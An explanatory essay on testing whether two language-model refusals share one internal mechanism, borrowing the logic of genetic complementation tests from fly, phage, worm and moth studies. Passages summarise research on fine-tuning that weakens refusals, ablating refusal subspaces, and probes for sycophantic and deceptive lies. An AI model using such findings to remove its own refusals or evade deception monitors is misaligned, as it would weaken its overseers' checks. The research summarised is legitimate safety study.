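# Testing whether two AI behaviours share one mechanism, using lessons from genetic complementation

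## What it means for two behaviours to share a mechanism, and how networks are tested

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train most of these models to decline certain requests. A model that declines to explain how to build a bomb will usually also decline to explain how to claim a tax refund with a stolen identity, and the two refusals will look similar, with an apology, a reason and perhaps an offer of something safer. One mechanism inside the network may produce both refusals, or two mechanisms may produce similar refusals because training rewarded the same sort of answer in both cases.

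A change that stops the model from declining weapons requests would probably also stop it from declining fraud requests if one mechanism produces both refusals. If there are two mechanisms, the model might still decline fraud requests as before.

The answer matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested three sets of 300 harmful examples on a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and training on any of them made the model more willing to write harmful code. A general set with no special connection to code did the most damage on every benchmark, so a developer who judged the sets only by their subject would have been wrong about which was most harmful.

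Ordinary skills interfere with each other too. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on one task, such as judging the sentiment of a review, and tested them on a very different one, such as translation. Performance on the second task generally fell, and it fell further when the two tasks shared more internal parts. Freezing the shared parts during training recovered some of the loss, which suggests that the sharing caused some of the harm.

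The same problem arises in monitoring. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict, for example, whether the model is lying. Ideally, a probe trained on one kind of lie would also catch others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on plain true and false statements scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to suit the user, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, estimated that matching probes to types of deception could improve detection by 0.108 on the same scale, compared with 0.032 for a single universal probe. The 0.108 figure is an upper bound because they picked the best probe after seeing the results.

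### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token of the prompt and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to those numbers. The running total is called the residual stream.

Two kinds of component take input from the stream and add their output back to it, so a component in an early layer can affect one many layers later. An attention head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons) works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The number of components is large but manageable. Google's Gemma-2-9B,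 for example, has 672 attention heads.

Some heads have fairly clear functions. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and now reaches "Ada" again. An early head has recorded at "Lovelace" that "Ada" came before it. A later head, called the induction head, finds that record and raises the logit of "Lovelace".

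The numbers in the stream at one position amount to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. The usual way to estimate one is by subtraction. For harmfulness, a researcher averages the activations over many harmful prompts, averages them again over matched harmless prompts, and takes the difference:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

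The researcher can then add a multiple of $v$ to an activation, or remove the activation's component along $v$, and see what the model does.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) treats the whole model as a graph, with components as nodes and their connections as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In practice, researchers accept a circuit when it reproduces most of the behaviour with the rest of the network disabled. However, the choice of nodes is partly a matter of convenience. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that single neurons and single heads tend to respond to several unrelated things. Finding the same head in two circuits is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems.

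### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest test of a component is ablation, which means switching it off and seeing what breaks. A crude way to do this is to set the component's output to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later layers may never have received it during training, so many researchers instead substitute the component's average output over a reference set of texts.

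Ablation is also indiscriminate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations carry the facts that the sentence is in English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component that handles any of these facts may spoil the answer, and the researcher will not know which fact the component handled.

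Activation patching narrows the question by using two prompts that differ in one respect. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Colosseum is in" and saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher does the same with "The Louvre is in", where the right answer is "Paris". In the patched run, the researcher gives the model one of the two prompts again but replaces the activation at one component with the value saved from the other prompt. The model then computes everything after that point as usual. The researcher compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", and repeats the procedure for each component of interest.

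As an invented example, suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 points in the clean run and trails by 4 in the corrupted run. The researcher then runs the Louvre prompt with one MLP block's output copied from the Colosseum run, and "Rome" leads by 2. The patch has restored 6 of the 8 lost points, or 75%.

That experiment used denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Although the procedures are reversed, the two tests are not symmetric.

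Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Noising picks out the head, the neuron and both input words, because corrupting any of them ruins the answer. Denoising picks out only the neuron. Restoring the neuron is enough because its saved value already contains the results of everything before it. Restoring the head alone fails because the word "Peace" is still corrupted. The pattern reverses when either of two heads can do the job, since noising one of them changes nothing and denoising either one is enough. Real networks contain such backup components, and some become active only after another component is damaged, an effect called self-repair.

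When denoising a component restores a behaviour, this shows that the component is sufficient with the rest of the network running, not that it is sufficient alone. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a tiny set of parameters whose removal sharply reduces harmful output. They claim only that these parameters are necessary, because keeping them and zeroing the rest collapses the model.

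The result also depends on the choice of prompts, because patching traces only the difference between them. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will locate parts that distinguish the two politicians but miss any part that represents only that the answer should be a country. For a refusal, a good corrupted prompt is a harmless request in nearly the same words. One pair in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) replaces illegal cannabis with heirloom tomatoes in a request to plan a hidden indoor growing operation.

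Suppose a model refuses both a fraud request and a weapons request, and a researcher replaces a component's activation in the weapons run with its activation from the fraud run. If the model still refuses, the component may carry the same signal in both runs, or it may have nothing to do with refusing. A second swap, using the activation from a harmless request, helps distinguish these possibilities. If the harmless activation ends the refusal and the fraud activation does not, the fraud activation can substitute for the weapons activation at that point in the network.

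### Four meanings of "shared"

People who say that two behaviours share a mechanism may mean that the same components take part in both, or that both vary along the same direction in activation space. They may also mean that the network performs the same computation for both, possibly with different components, or that the same earlier signal triggers both. These claims are often true together, and researchers often conflate them, but none of them guarantees the others.

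In a made-up model, an early attention head adds a signal for "harmful" to the residual stream. One late MLP block turns that signal into a refusal when the subject is weapons, and a different late block does the same, by the same rule, when the subject is fraud. The two refusals share an upstream cause and use the same computation, but their late components differ. Destroying the early head ends both refusals, while destroying the weapons block ends only the refusal about weapons. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would therefore report one mechanism, and a researcher who ran only the second would report two, even if both did their experiments correctly.

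Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) report cases of this kind in real models in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. They held the components fixed, varied the task, and found that the same heads did different work. Each prompt stated whether three links, A to B, B to C and A to C, were present. One instruction asked whether a path ran from A through B to C, and the other asked only about the direct link from A to C. In one small model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the instruction more than doubled one head's influence on a later head (from 0.0107 to 0.0238 in their units) and reversed the sign of its influence on another. In two larger models, editing an early activation changed which of the stated facts the same heads responded to, while the written instruction stayed the same.

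*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case. The researchers gave models short stories about objects that were either in a box from the start ("the peach is in Box 1") or put there later ("Put the watch into Box 1"). In CodeLlama-13B, the heads that link objects to boxes were mostly different for the two kinds of sentence. Yet when the researchers patched this group of heads from one circuit into the other, it worked better than any other group they tried. The two circuits also seem to pass information about position through the same subspace (a small set of directions), since the subspace found with one kind of sentence worked just as well for the other.

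Comparing directions can also mislead. Park and colleagues took the direction for one category of harm and removed the part that lay along a general harmfulness direction, leaving a remainder at right angles to general harmfulness at that layer. Adding this remainder to harmless prompts still tended to push later layers towards general harmfulness, more than random right-angled directions did. Two signals that don't overlap at one layer can therefore converge at later ones, and a researcher who compares directions at a single layer may miss the connection. Ying and colleagues found a direction that separates truth from falsehood across all their kinds of statement, but pushing the model along it made its answers slightly worse, while narrower directions improved them. The model may not be using the general direction, even though researchers can find it.

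Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, deleted the subspace tied to one category of refusal and measured the effect on the others. The effects were lopsided. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the subspace for deceptive requests disturbed other refusals widely, while deleting the subspace for sexual content had a more local effect. Some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, while some with low overlap affected each other strongly. The researchers describe the far-reaching categories as upstream control points. That is a reasonable guess, but the lopsidedness alone does not establish which signal comes first. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found a similar lopsidedness across 67 behaviours when they added directions instead of deleting them, and similarity between behaviours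 did not account for it.

"Same computation" is the hardest of the four claims to define. The most developed attempt is causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out its theory. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, such as "decide whether the request is harmful, and refuse if it is", and matches each of its variables to some part of the network. The researcher then sets the algorithm's "harmful" variable to the value it would have for a different request, and patches the matching part of the network with its activation from that same request. If the two outputs agree over many such swaps, the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network, and the rate of agreement measures how faithful it is. Patching and ablation are both special cases of causal abstraction.

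On this account, two refusals share a computation when the same algorithm fits both, even if different heads carry it out. But the result depends on how detailed an algorithm the researcher chooses. A description as coarse as "detect harm, then refuse" might fit almost any pair of refusals, while a sufficiently fine one would fit no pair. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for estimating whether two models have the same interpretation without first working out what it is, though it compares models rather than behaviours of one model.

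### Showing that a part matters and showing what it does

If a researcher ablates an attention head and both refusals disappear, the head matters to both, but its function is still unknown. It could be detecting harm, producing the apology, or supplying something generic that later layers need to work at all. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role, and argue that the field has often written as if it had established a component's role when it had only established its relevance.

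When experimenters abruptly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the finch's singing fails at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so its dramatic effect was a poor guide to what the region itself contributes. A related problem arises in neural networks, where later components can partly make up for an ablated head. In both cases, the measured change always combines the loss of the part with the response of everything else.

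Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation the component performs, then deriving what should change, where, and what should stay the same. If the head behind the two refusals detects harm, patching its output from a bomb request into a request for a cake recipe should make the model more likely to judge the recipe harmful when asked. If the head only composes apologies, the same patch might produce a refusal but should leave that judgement unchanged. Either result would be better evidence about whether the refusals share a mechanism than another ablation. Hu and colleagues add that an algorithm can stay stable while the components that carry it out change, so failing to find common heads does not settle whether two behaviours share a mechanism.

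Interpretability researchers have taken some of their vocabulary for such experiments from genetics, where a knockout experiment disables a gene to find out what the organism can no longer do. *Interpretability in the Wild* calls the removal of components a knockout, and Olsson and colleagues write of knocking out induction heads. A knockout deals with one defect at a time. For two defects that look alike, geneticists use a separate procedure, the complementation test, which combines two defective copies to see whether normal function returns.

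## How geneticists decide whether two mutations hit the same gene

The complementation test works because most animals and plants are diploid, meaning they have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, and so two copies of nearly every gene. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for one protein, and its different versions are called alleles. An individual is homozygous for a gene if its two copies are the same allele and heterozygous if they differ.

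Geneticists call the normal form of a gene or an organism the wild type. Many mutations stop a gene from producing a working protein, and most of these are recessive, because one intact copy usually makes enough protein for the organism to look normal. The defect appears only in an individual with no intact copy.

Defects in different genes can have the same visible effect. *Complementation tests and Allelism*, a chapter of an open textbook on LibreTexts, gives the example of a purple flower. The enzyme from gene A turns one colourless compound into another, and the enzyme from gene B turns that second compound into purple pigment. A plant missing either enzyme has white flowers, so you can't tell from the petals which one is missing.

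### A cross between two white-eyed flies

Suppose a fruit fly needs two enzymes to make red eye pigment (real flies need more). A geneticist has two true-breeding strains of white-eyed flies and wants to know whether the same gene is broken in both. Capital letters stand for working alleles and small letters for broken ones.

The geneticist first crosses each strain with normal red-eyed flies. If the offspring have red eyes, the mutation in that strain is recessive and the test can go ahead. A dominant mutation would turn the offspring's eyes white whatever the other parent contributed, so crossing the two strains would not show whether their mutations are in the same gene.

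Now the geneticist crosses the white-eyed strains with each other. If one strain is *aaBB* and the other *AAbb*, the first passes on *a* and *B* and the second passes on *A* and *b*, so all the offspring are *AaBb*. They have one working copy of each gene, so they make both enzymes and their eyes are red. Because the offspring have red eyes, the two strains are said to complement each other.

If both strains have a broken gene A, the offspring get a broken copy from each parent. Their two good copies of gene B can't make the missing enzyme, so their eyes stay white. This happens even if the parents have different mutations in gene A, such as a lost letter of DNA near the start in one and a long missing piece near the end in the other. Macmillan's *Complementation Tests Determine Whether Different Recessive Mutations Are in the Same Gene* explains that the offspring are mutant because neither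 allele supplies a functional copy. The offspring would also have white eyes if one of the strains had defects in both genes, so a failure to complement means that the strains share at least one broken gene, but they may differ in others.

The red-eyed offspring still carry both defects, each masked by an intact copy of the gene. If they mate with one another, and the two genes lie on different chromosomes, about 7 in 16 of the next generation will have white eyes again.

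With more than two strains, the geneticist crosses them in pairs and puts strains that fail to complement each other into the same complementation group. An open textbook from ROTEL gives an example with six white-flowered strains. Strains 1, 5 and 6 fail to complement one another, strains 3 and 4 fail to complement each other, and strain 2 complements all the rest. The strains therefore form three groups, which probably represent at least three genes. There may be more, because a seventh strain could complement all six.

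Geneticists can do all this without knowing which chromosome a mutation is on, what the gene's protein does, or even that genes consist of DNA. The members of a complementation group have in common only that none can supply what the others lack. The group is therefore a unit of function, and geneticists can locate it later by other methods.

### Lewis and the arrangement of two mutations

In the simple cross, each mutation comes from a different parent, so the two lie on separate chromosomes of a pair. Geneticists call this arrangement trans. In the cis arrangement, both mutations lie on the same chromosome and its partner has neither. Both kinds of fly carry the same two mutations and the same amount of normal DNA, so any difference between them must come from the arrangement.

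Alfred Sturtevant looked for such a difference in 1928 with two fruit fly mutations, Delta and Hairless, which lie some distance apart on one chromosome, but found none. Edward Lewis, then a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, found a striking one with Star, a dominant mutation that makes the eye slightly small and rough, and asteroid, a recessive one that also roughens the eye. These two mutations lie much closer together than Delta and Hairless. Lewis reported the work in *A Genetic and Cytological Analysis of a Tandem Duplication* (1942) and published it as a paper in 1945.

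Flies with the two mutations in trans had extremely small eyes with many fused facets, and large sections of their wing veins were missing. Flies with the same mutations in cis had normal wings and looked like flies with Star alone. On Lewis's rough scale, where 1 is a normal eye and higher numbers are worse, Star alone scored about 3 and the trans flies about 8.

The cis flies were hard to obtain. To put both mutations on one chromosome, Lewis relied on recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes when an animal makes eggs or sperm. Star and asteroid are so close together that he estimated an exchange between them in only 1 to 4 of every 10,000 eggs. He expected the double-mutant chromosome to cause worse eyes than Star alone, but found no flies with such eyes among 11,141 offspring. In one of the crosses he had included a suppressor of Star, in case the flies he wanted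 were dying. He may have missed them, since he later learned that they look like ordinary Star flies. He eventually bred them from a stock with a short duplicated piece of chromosome, and confirmed what they were by recovering an unchanged asteroid mutation from their descendants.

### The cis control

Lewis's comparison became the control for the complementation test. In the table, a slash separates the two chromosomes of a pair, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are defects at two different places in gene A.

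| | Cis: both defects on one chromosome | Trans: one defect on each chromosome |
|---|---|---|
| Different genes | $a\,b\,/\,A\,B$: one working A and one working B, so normal | $a\,B\,/\,A\,b$: one working A and one working B, so normal |
| Same gene | $a_1a_2\,/\,A$: one working A, so normal | $a_1\,/\,a_2$: no working A, so defective |

When the defects are in different genes, the cis and trans arrangements have the same effect, because both leave one working copy of each gene. When the defects are in the same gene, the cis arrangement puts both in one copy and leaves the other intact, while the trans arrangement puts one in each copy, so neither copy works.

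When a trans cross gives defective offspring, the cis cross serves as a control. If the cis offspring are normal, the organism can tolerate this pair of mutations, and the trans result is good evidence that they are in the same gene. If the cis offspring are also defective, the combination may be harmful for some other reason, such as a combined shortage from two genes each working at half supply, and the trans result is little evidence of whether the gene is the same. Many researchers omit the control because building the double mutant can be as laborious as it was for Lewis. Even with the control, the rules have exceptions.

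Star and asteroid fit the lower row of the table fairly well, although Star is dominant, which makes it poorly suited to the test. Lewis nevertheless took them to be two neighbouring genes, because recombination could separate them, and concluded that the action of one depended on which allele of the other lay beside it. The result alone doesn't rule out that explanation. Other geneticists found similar cases in other organisms and called them pseudo-alleles, meaning mutations that behave like alleles of one gene even though recombination can separate them. The name reflects an assumption that recombination happens only between genes.

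### Benzer and the cistron

Seymour Benzer tested that assumption with phage T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Phages with mutations in the rII region of their DNA grow on one strain of the bacterium, B, but not on another, K12. According to Harvard's *Benzer Phage System*, an rII mutation cuts growth on K12 by a factor of more than a hundred million. Benzer could therefore grow the mutants on B, mix them, and use K12 to pick out a single normal phage among an enormous number of mutants.

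A phage has only one copy of each gene, so Benzer could not cross phages as Lewis crossed flies. Instead he infected the same K12 cells with two different rII mutants at once, giving each cell two copies of the region, as in a diploid cell. If the mutants lack different functions, each supplies what the other is missing, and both multiply. If they lack the same function, neither can multiply. The cis control pairs a phage carrying both mutations with a normal phage.

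The rII mutants fell into two groups, A and B. Any mutant from group A could grow together with any mutant from group B, but two mutants from the same group could not. The rII region therefore contained two units of function, even though mutations in either one appeared to have the same effect.

Recombination could also produce growth in these experiments, so geneticists had to distinguish it from complementation. Recombination between two mutants creates a few normal phages, which can grow on K12 by themselves. Complementation allows growth in most of the doubly infected cells, but nearly all the offspring are mutants that could not grow on K12 if they infected it alone.

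Benzer used the rare recombinants to map the region. *Fine Structure of a Genetic Region in Bacteriophage* (1955) describes it as finely divisible by both mutation and recombination, and compares its mutants to the pseudo-alleles of other organisms. Recombination could separate mutations within group A, just as it had separated Star from asteroid, yet those mutations still failed to complement one another. So separating two mutations by recombination did not prove that they belonged to different units of function. In 1957 Benzer named such a unit a cistron, after the cis and trans arrangements that define it. Most biologists now use "gene" for much the same thing.

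He had divided the rII region into A and B without needing a map of any kind. His later paper *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure* examined the region's layout further, using purely qualitative questions, such as whether two parts of the structure touch, instead of measured distances.

### Brenner's worms

Sydney Brenner applied the test to behaviour. He wanted to know how genes specify a nervous system, and he chose to study *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 600 cells outside its reproductive system, about half of them neurons. In *The Genetics of Caenorhabditis Elegans* (1974), he characterised about 300 mutants and assigned them to about 100 genes. Most of the mutants were "uncoordinated", a label that covered anything from slightly odd movement to paralysis.

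Paralysed males can't mate, so Brenner needed an indirect cross. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which fertilise their own eggs but can also mate with the rare males. He mated a mutant hermaphrodite, $m_1/m_1$, with normal males. Its sons were $+/m_1$, with + marking the wild-type allele. They could move and mate because the mutation was recessive. He then mated these sons with hermaphrodites of a second mutant strain, $m_2/m_2$.

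In the next generation he looked only at males, because a hermaphrodite might have come from self-fertilisation, which would make it $m_2/m_2$ and uncoordinated whatever the other mutation was. Half of the males get a wild-type allele from their father and move normally. The other half are $m_1/m_2$, and if they are uncoordinated, the mutations fail to complement. If all the males move normally, the mutations complement. When two mutations fail to complement, the chance that ten males all move normally is about one in a thousand ($1/2^{10}$).

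Brenner's main collection yielded 259 mutants with recessive mutations on chromosomes other than the sex chromosome. These mutations defined 77 genes, an average of 3.4 mutants per gene. Testing every pair would have taken more than 33,000 crosses, so once there were many complementation groups, Brenner first worked out which chromosome a new mutation was on and tested it only against others on that chromosome. Many of the genes with a single known mutant were identified more by map position than by exhaustive complementation tests.

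Appearance was an unreliable guide to which gene was mutated. Two mutants in the gene *unc-17* differed in size, in how badly they moved and in whether they resisted the insecticide lannate, yet they did not complement. In another experiment, Brenner selected 14 worms that could move well on the drug tetramisole, and their mutations were in four different genes. He had already found three of these genes in his collection of uncoordinated worms, and when he tested those older mutants, they were also resistant to the drug.

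Some behaviours matched a single gene exactly. All 21 worms with a distinctive twitch fell into one group, *unc-22*, and Brenner concluded that only one gene can mutate to cause the twitch. That is a reasonable inference from 21 independent mutants if his search did not favour some genes over others, but he knew that it sometimes did. He found three *unc-44* mutants in a small, careful search but only two in the main search, where he might have expected about thirty. He had overlooked such mutants on crowded plates because they are small, paralysed and slow to grow.

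Whether a twitcher mutation is recessive also depends on the trait being measured. A worm with one normal and one mutant copy of *unc-22* does not twitch, but it partly resists tetramisole. The mutation is therefore recessive for twitching but not fully recessive for tetramisole resistance. Researchers have to specify which trait a complementation test uses and check that the mutations are recessive for that trait.

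### Two strains of resistant moth

Researchers still use the test even when they can sequence the genes. The pink bollworm is a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton. Farmers have fought it with cotton engineered to produce Cry2Ab, a toxin from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, but bollworms in India have evolved resistance. In *Shared and Independent Genetic Basis of Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry2Ab* (2020), Fabrick, LeRoy and colleagues compared two American laboratory strains, Bt4-R2 and BX-R, that had become resistant independently. They already knew that resistance in Bt4-R2 was associated with recessive mutations in the gene *PgABCA2*.

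Here the mutant trait is survival. If the two strains had recessive mutations in different genes, their offspring would have an intact copy of each gene, and the toxin would kill them. High survival would mean that the mutations fail to complement.

The researchers mated single pairs of moths, one from each strain, and raised 20 families, ten with a BX-R father and ten with a BX-R mother. They put 17 to 32 newly hatched caterpillars from each family on food with 10 micrograms of toxin per millilitre and counted the survivors after 18 days. They also crossed each resistant strain with a susceptible one to check that resistance was recessive. The figures below are averages, adjusted for deaths on food without toxin.

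| Parents | Offspring surviving the toxin |
|---|---|
| Both Bt4-R2 | 94.0% |
| Both BX-R | 92.9% |
| Both susceptible | 0% |
| Bt4-R2 and susceptible | 0% |
| BX-R mother, susceptible father | 20.7% |
| BX-R father, susceptible mother | 43.9% |
| BX-R mother, Bt4-R2 father | 69% |
| BX-R father, Bt4-R2 mother | 89% |

Survival averaged 78.8% across the 20 families. Some of BX-R's offspring would have survived with any partner, because the cross between BX-R and susceptible moths showed that its resistance was not fully recessive. That cross is therefore a fairer baseline than the 0% expected from recessive mutations in different genes. Survival was more than 40 percentage points higher when the partner came from Bt4-R2 than when it was susceptible, so the two strains share at least one gene that contributes to resistance.

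Sequencing suggested that the two strains have different mutations in the same gene. Every Bt4-R2 moth that Fabrick and colleagues examined had a mutation in *PgABCA2* that none of the BX-R moths had. But eight of nine RNA copies of the gene from BX-R caterpillars contained a premature stop signal, which would cut the protein short. The deletions that caused these stop signals were not in the DNA, and the researchers attribute most of them to errors in splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins the RNA before using it.

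The families also varied more than a single shared gene would explain. More than 99% of the caterpillars survived in six families, but fewer than 70% did in five, and only 24% in one. Members of a laboratory strain need not all be resistant for the same reason. In the families with low survival, the BX-R parent probably got at least part of its resistance from another gene, which the researchers have not identified. They had found BX-R's resistance to be completely recessive about a decade and more than 100 generations earlier, and they suspect that the other mechanism became more common in the strain after that.

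## Where the genetic test gives the wrong answer

One of the bollworm strains probably had more than one cause of resistance, but the complementation test can mislead even when each strain has a single recessive mutation and the test is done correctly. Hawley and Gilliland (2006), in *Sometimes the result is not the answer*, call the test highly effective and accurate in most cases, but they also describe exceptions. Two mutations in the same gene sometimes complement each other, which makes one gene look like two, and mutations in different genes sometimes fail to complement, which makes two genes look like one.

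Most of the causes can arise in any system where one part does several jobs or several parts work as a unit, so a similar test on a neural network could go wrong in similar ways.

### Mutations in one gene that complement each other

Geneticists call this intragenic complementation. In *C. elegans*, the cause they report most often is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. For example, the gene *lin-3* encodes a signalling protein that the worm needs to form the vulva and the male's mating spicules, to be fertile and to survive.

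*Complementation* (Yook, 2005), a chapter of the online reference WormBook, compares two *lin-3* mutations. The *e1417* mutation damages regulatory DNA that switches the gene on in the cell that triggers vulval development. Worms with two copies have a defective vulva, but the males' spicules are normal. The *n1058* mutation damages a site needed for splicing, and probably leaves the worm with a shortened protein or too little of it. Worms with this mutation have poor spicules, low fertility and low viability, but their vulvas are nearly normal.

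A worm with one copy of each mutation forms its vulva properly. The *n1058* copy still has the regulatory DNA that *e1417* lacks, so it can supply enough protein in the right cell. Under the usual rule, a geneticist would conclude that the mutations are in different genes. The cross does reveal two separate functions, but both belong to the same gene.

The gene *gld-1* is similar. Its protein works during the production of both sperm and eggs. One class of mutation leaves the worm with only sperm and another leaves it with only eggs, but worms with one mutation of each class are normal.

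Other cases arise because many proteins work only as groups of subunits. If the two copies of a gene have different mutations, the cell makes two kinds of faulty subunit, which can assemble with each other. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested in 1964 that one subunit might then correct the other. A subunit that would misfold when grouped with identical subunits could hold its shape next to a partner that is normal where it is faulty.

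Yook offers the worm gene *let-2* as a possible example. It codes for a chain of collagen, a structural protein whose chains wind together and then join into a lattice. An early search found four *let-2* mutations, each of which complemented at least one other mutation in the gene. A later search found eight more, with a similarly complicated pattern of complementation. The mildest mutation, *b246*, complemented all the others, perhaps because its nearly normal chains stabilised assemblies that also contained more badly damaged ones. The most severe, *mn153*, complemented only *b246*. A geneticist who had found only two of these mutations, and saw them complement each other, might have concluded that they were in different genes.

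A recent study of a human enzyme found that function can return without either subunit correcting the other. The gene *ASS1* codes for an enzyme that helps the body dispose of ammonia, and people with two defective copies have citrullinemia type I, a disease that in its severe form can kill newborns. Lo, Cromie and colleagues (2026), in *Functional profiling of 2,193 ASS1 missense variants*, replaced yeast's own version of the gene with the human one. They made 2,193 variants of the human gene, each changing one amino acid in the enzyme, and measured how well the yeast grew without arginine, which it can make only if the enzyme works. Yeast with the intact human gene, its DNA sequence adapted to yeast, grew 98% as well as ordinary yeast. Yeast with either of two known disease variants grew 0% or 1% as well.

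The enzyme consists of four identical subunits, and its active sites, where the chemical reaction happens, combine amino acids from neighbouring subunits. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two subunits and two active sites, each site made from part P of one subunit and part Q of the other. One variant damages P and the other damages Q. If both subunits are the same variant, each site contains a damaged part and neither works. If the subunits are different variants, one site gets both damaged parts, while the other gets both good parts and works normally.

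Lo and colleagues call this "variant sequestration" because both defects end up in the same few active sites, leaving the others intact. When they tested variants at these positions, some combinations restored function as the model predicts. So two variants that are each disabling may be less harmful together, and a doctor who knows only their separate effects could misjudge how ill a child with both will be.

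The usual control for intragenic complementation is a null allele, which performs none of the gene's functions and makes no subunit that could join a mixed assembly. It should therefore fail to complement any other defective allele of the same gene. The null allele of *lin-3* fails to complement either *e1417* or *n1058*, which is good evidence that both mutations are in the same gene.

Even this control has exceptions. Worms with two copies of *sc101*, a mutation in the collagen gene *sqt-1*, roll to the left as they move. Yook reports that worms with one copy of *sc101* and one null allele do not roll. The faulty collagen seems to interfere with normal assembly. The null allele restores function because it makes no collagen, which leaves only half as much of the faulty kind, too little to do harm.

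### Mutations in different genes that fail to complement

Geneticists call the opposite error second-site noncomplementation. Stearns and Botstein (1988), in *Unlinked Noncomplementation*, deliberately looked for it while studying microtubules, the thin rods that move chromosomes apart when a cell divides. The rods are chains of paired α-tubulin and β-tubulin molecules. Yeast has one gene for β-tubulin, *TUB2*, and two for α-tubulin, *TUB1* and *TUB3*.

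Stearns and Botstein had several yeast strains with recessive *TUB2* mutations that stopped them from growing in the cold. They exposed other yeast to a chemical that causes mutations, raised about 20,000 colonies, and mated each one with a *TUB2* mutant and with a normal strain. They looked for colonies whose offspring grew in the cold when the other parent was normal but not when it was the *TUB2* mutant. The cross with a normal strain let them discard dominant mutations, which would have stopped growth in both crosses.

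Three colonies met the requirement. Two of them had new mutations in *TUB2*, as the usual rule predicts, but the third had a mutation in *TUB1*. Stearns and Botstein then tested 15,000 more colonies against this *TUB1* mutation. They found two new mutations in *TUB1*, one in *TUB2* and one in *TUB3*. Of the seven mutations that failed to complement the mutation they were tested against, three were in a different gene from it.

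That is a high error rate for such a well-regarded test. But geneticists usually test mutations they have already mapped to the same small region of a chromosome, which rules out most mutations in other genes. Stearns and Botstein mapped theirs afterwards, and chose genes whose products they expected to fit together.

At 16 °C, the *TUB1* mutation clearly failed to complement only two of the six *TUB2* mutations that Stearns and Botstein tried. One was the most sensitive to cold and the other was among the mildest, so the failure did not depend simply on how much damage each mutation did. Stearns and Botstein suspected that particular faulty α-tubulins and β-tubulins were interacting, and proposed two ways this might happen.

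Consider a cell with one good and one bad copy of each gene. Half of its α-tubulin is faulty, and so is half of its β-tubulin. If they pair at random, the share of pairs with no faulty member is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

A cell with only one of the mutations has twice as many good pairs as a cell with both. Perhaps yeast can grow in the cold with half the normal number of good pairs but not with a quarter. Alternatively, pairs with two faulty members, also a quarter of the total, might jam the end of a growing microtubule and spoil the whole rod. Extra normal tubulin would fix a shortage of good pairs but not the jamming.

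Stearns and Botstein wanted to replace the faulty *TUB1* allele with a null allele, which makes no protein and so cannot interfere with anything. But yeast with only one copy of *TUB1* is already unhealthy and soon has the wrong number of chromosomes.

A similar experiment did work in fruit flies. *Interacting genes that affect microtubule function* (Regan and Fuller, 1988) describes a recessive mutation in a gene called *haywire* that failed to complement certain mutations in a β-tubulin gene used in the testis. A chromosome missing the whole *haywire* region complemented the same mutations. The flies in both crosses had one good copy of *haywire*, so the loss of the other copy could not explain the failure. It required the faulty protein to be present. A follow-up, *Interacting genes that affect microtubule function in Drosophila melanogaster* (1990), suggested that this protein acts as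 a "structural poison".

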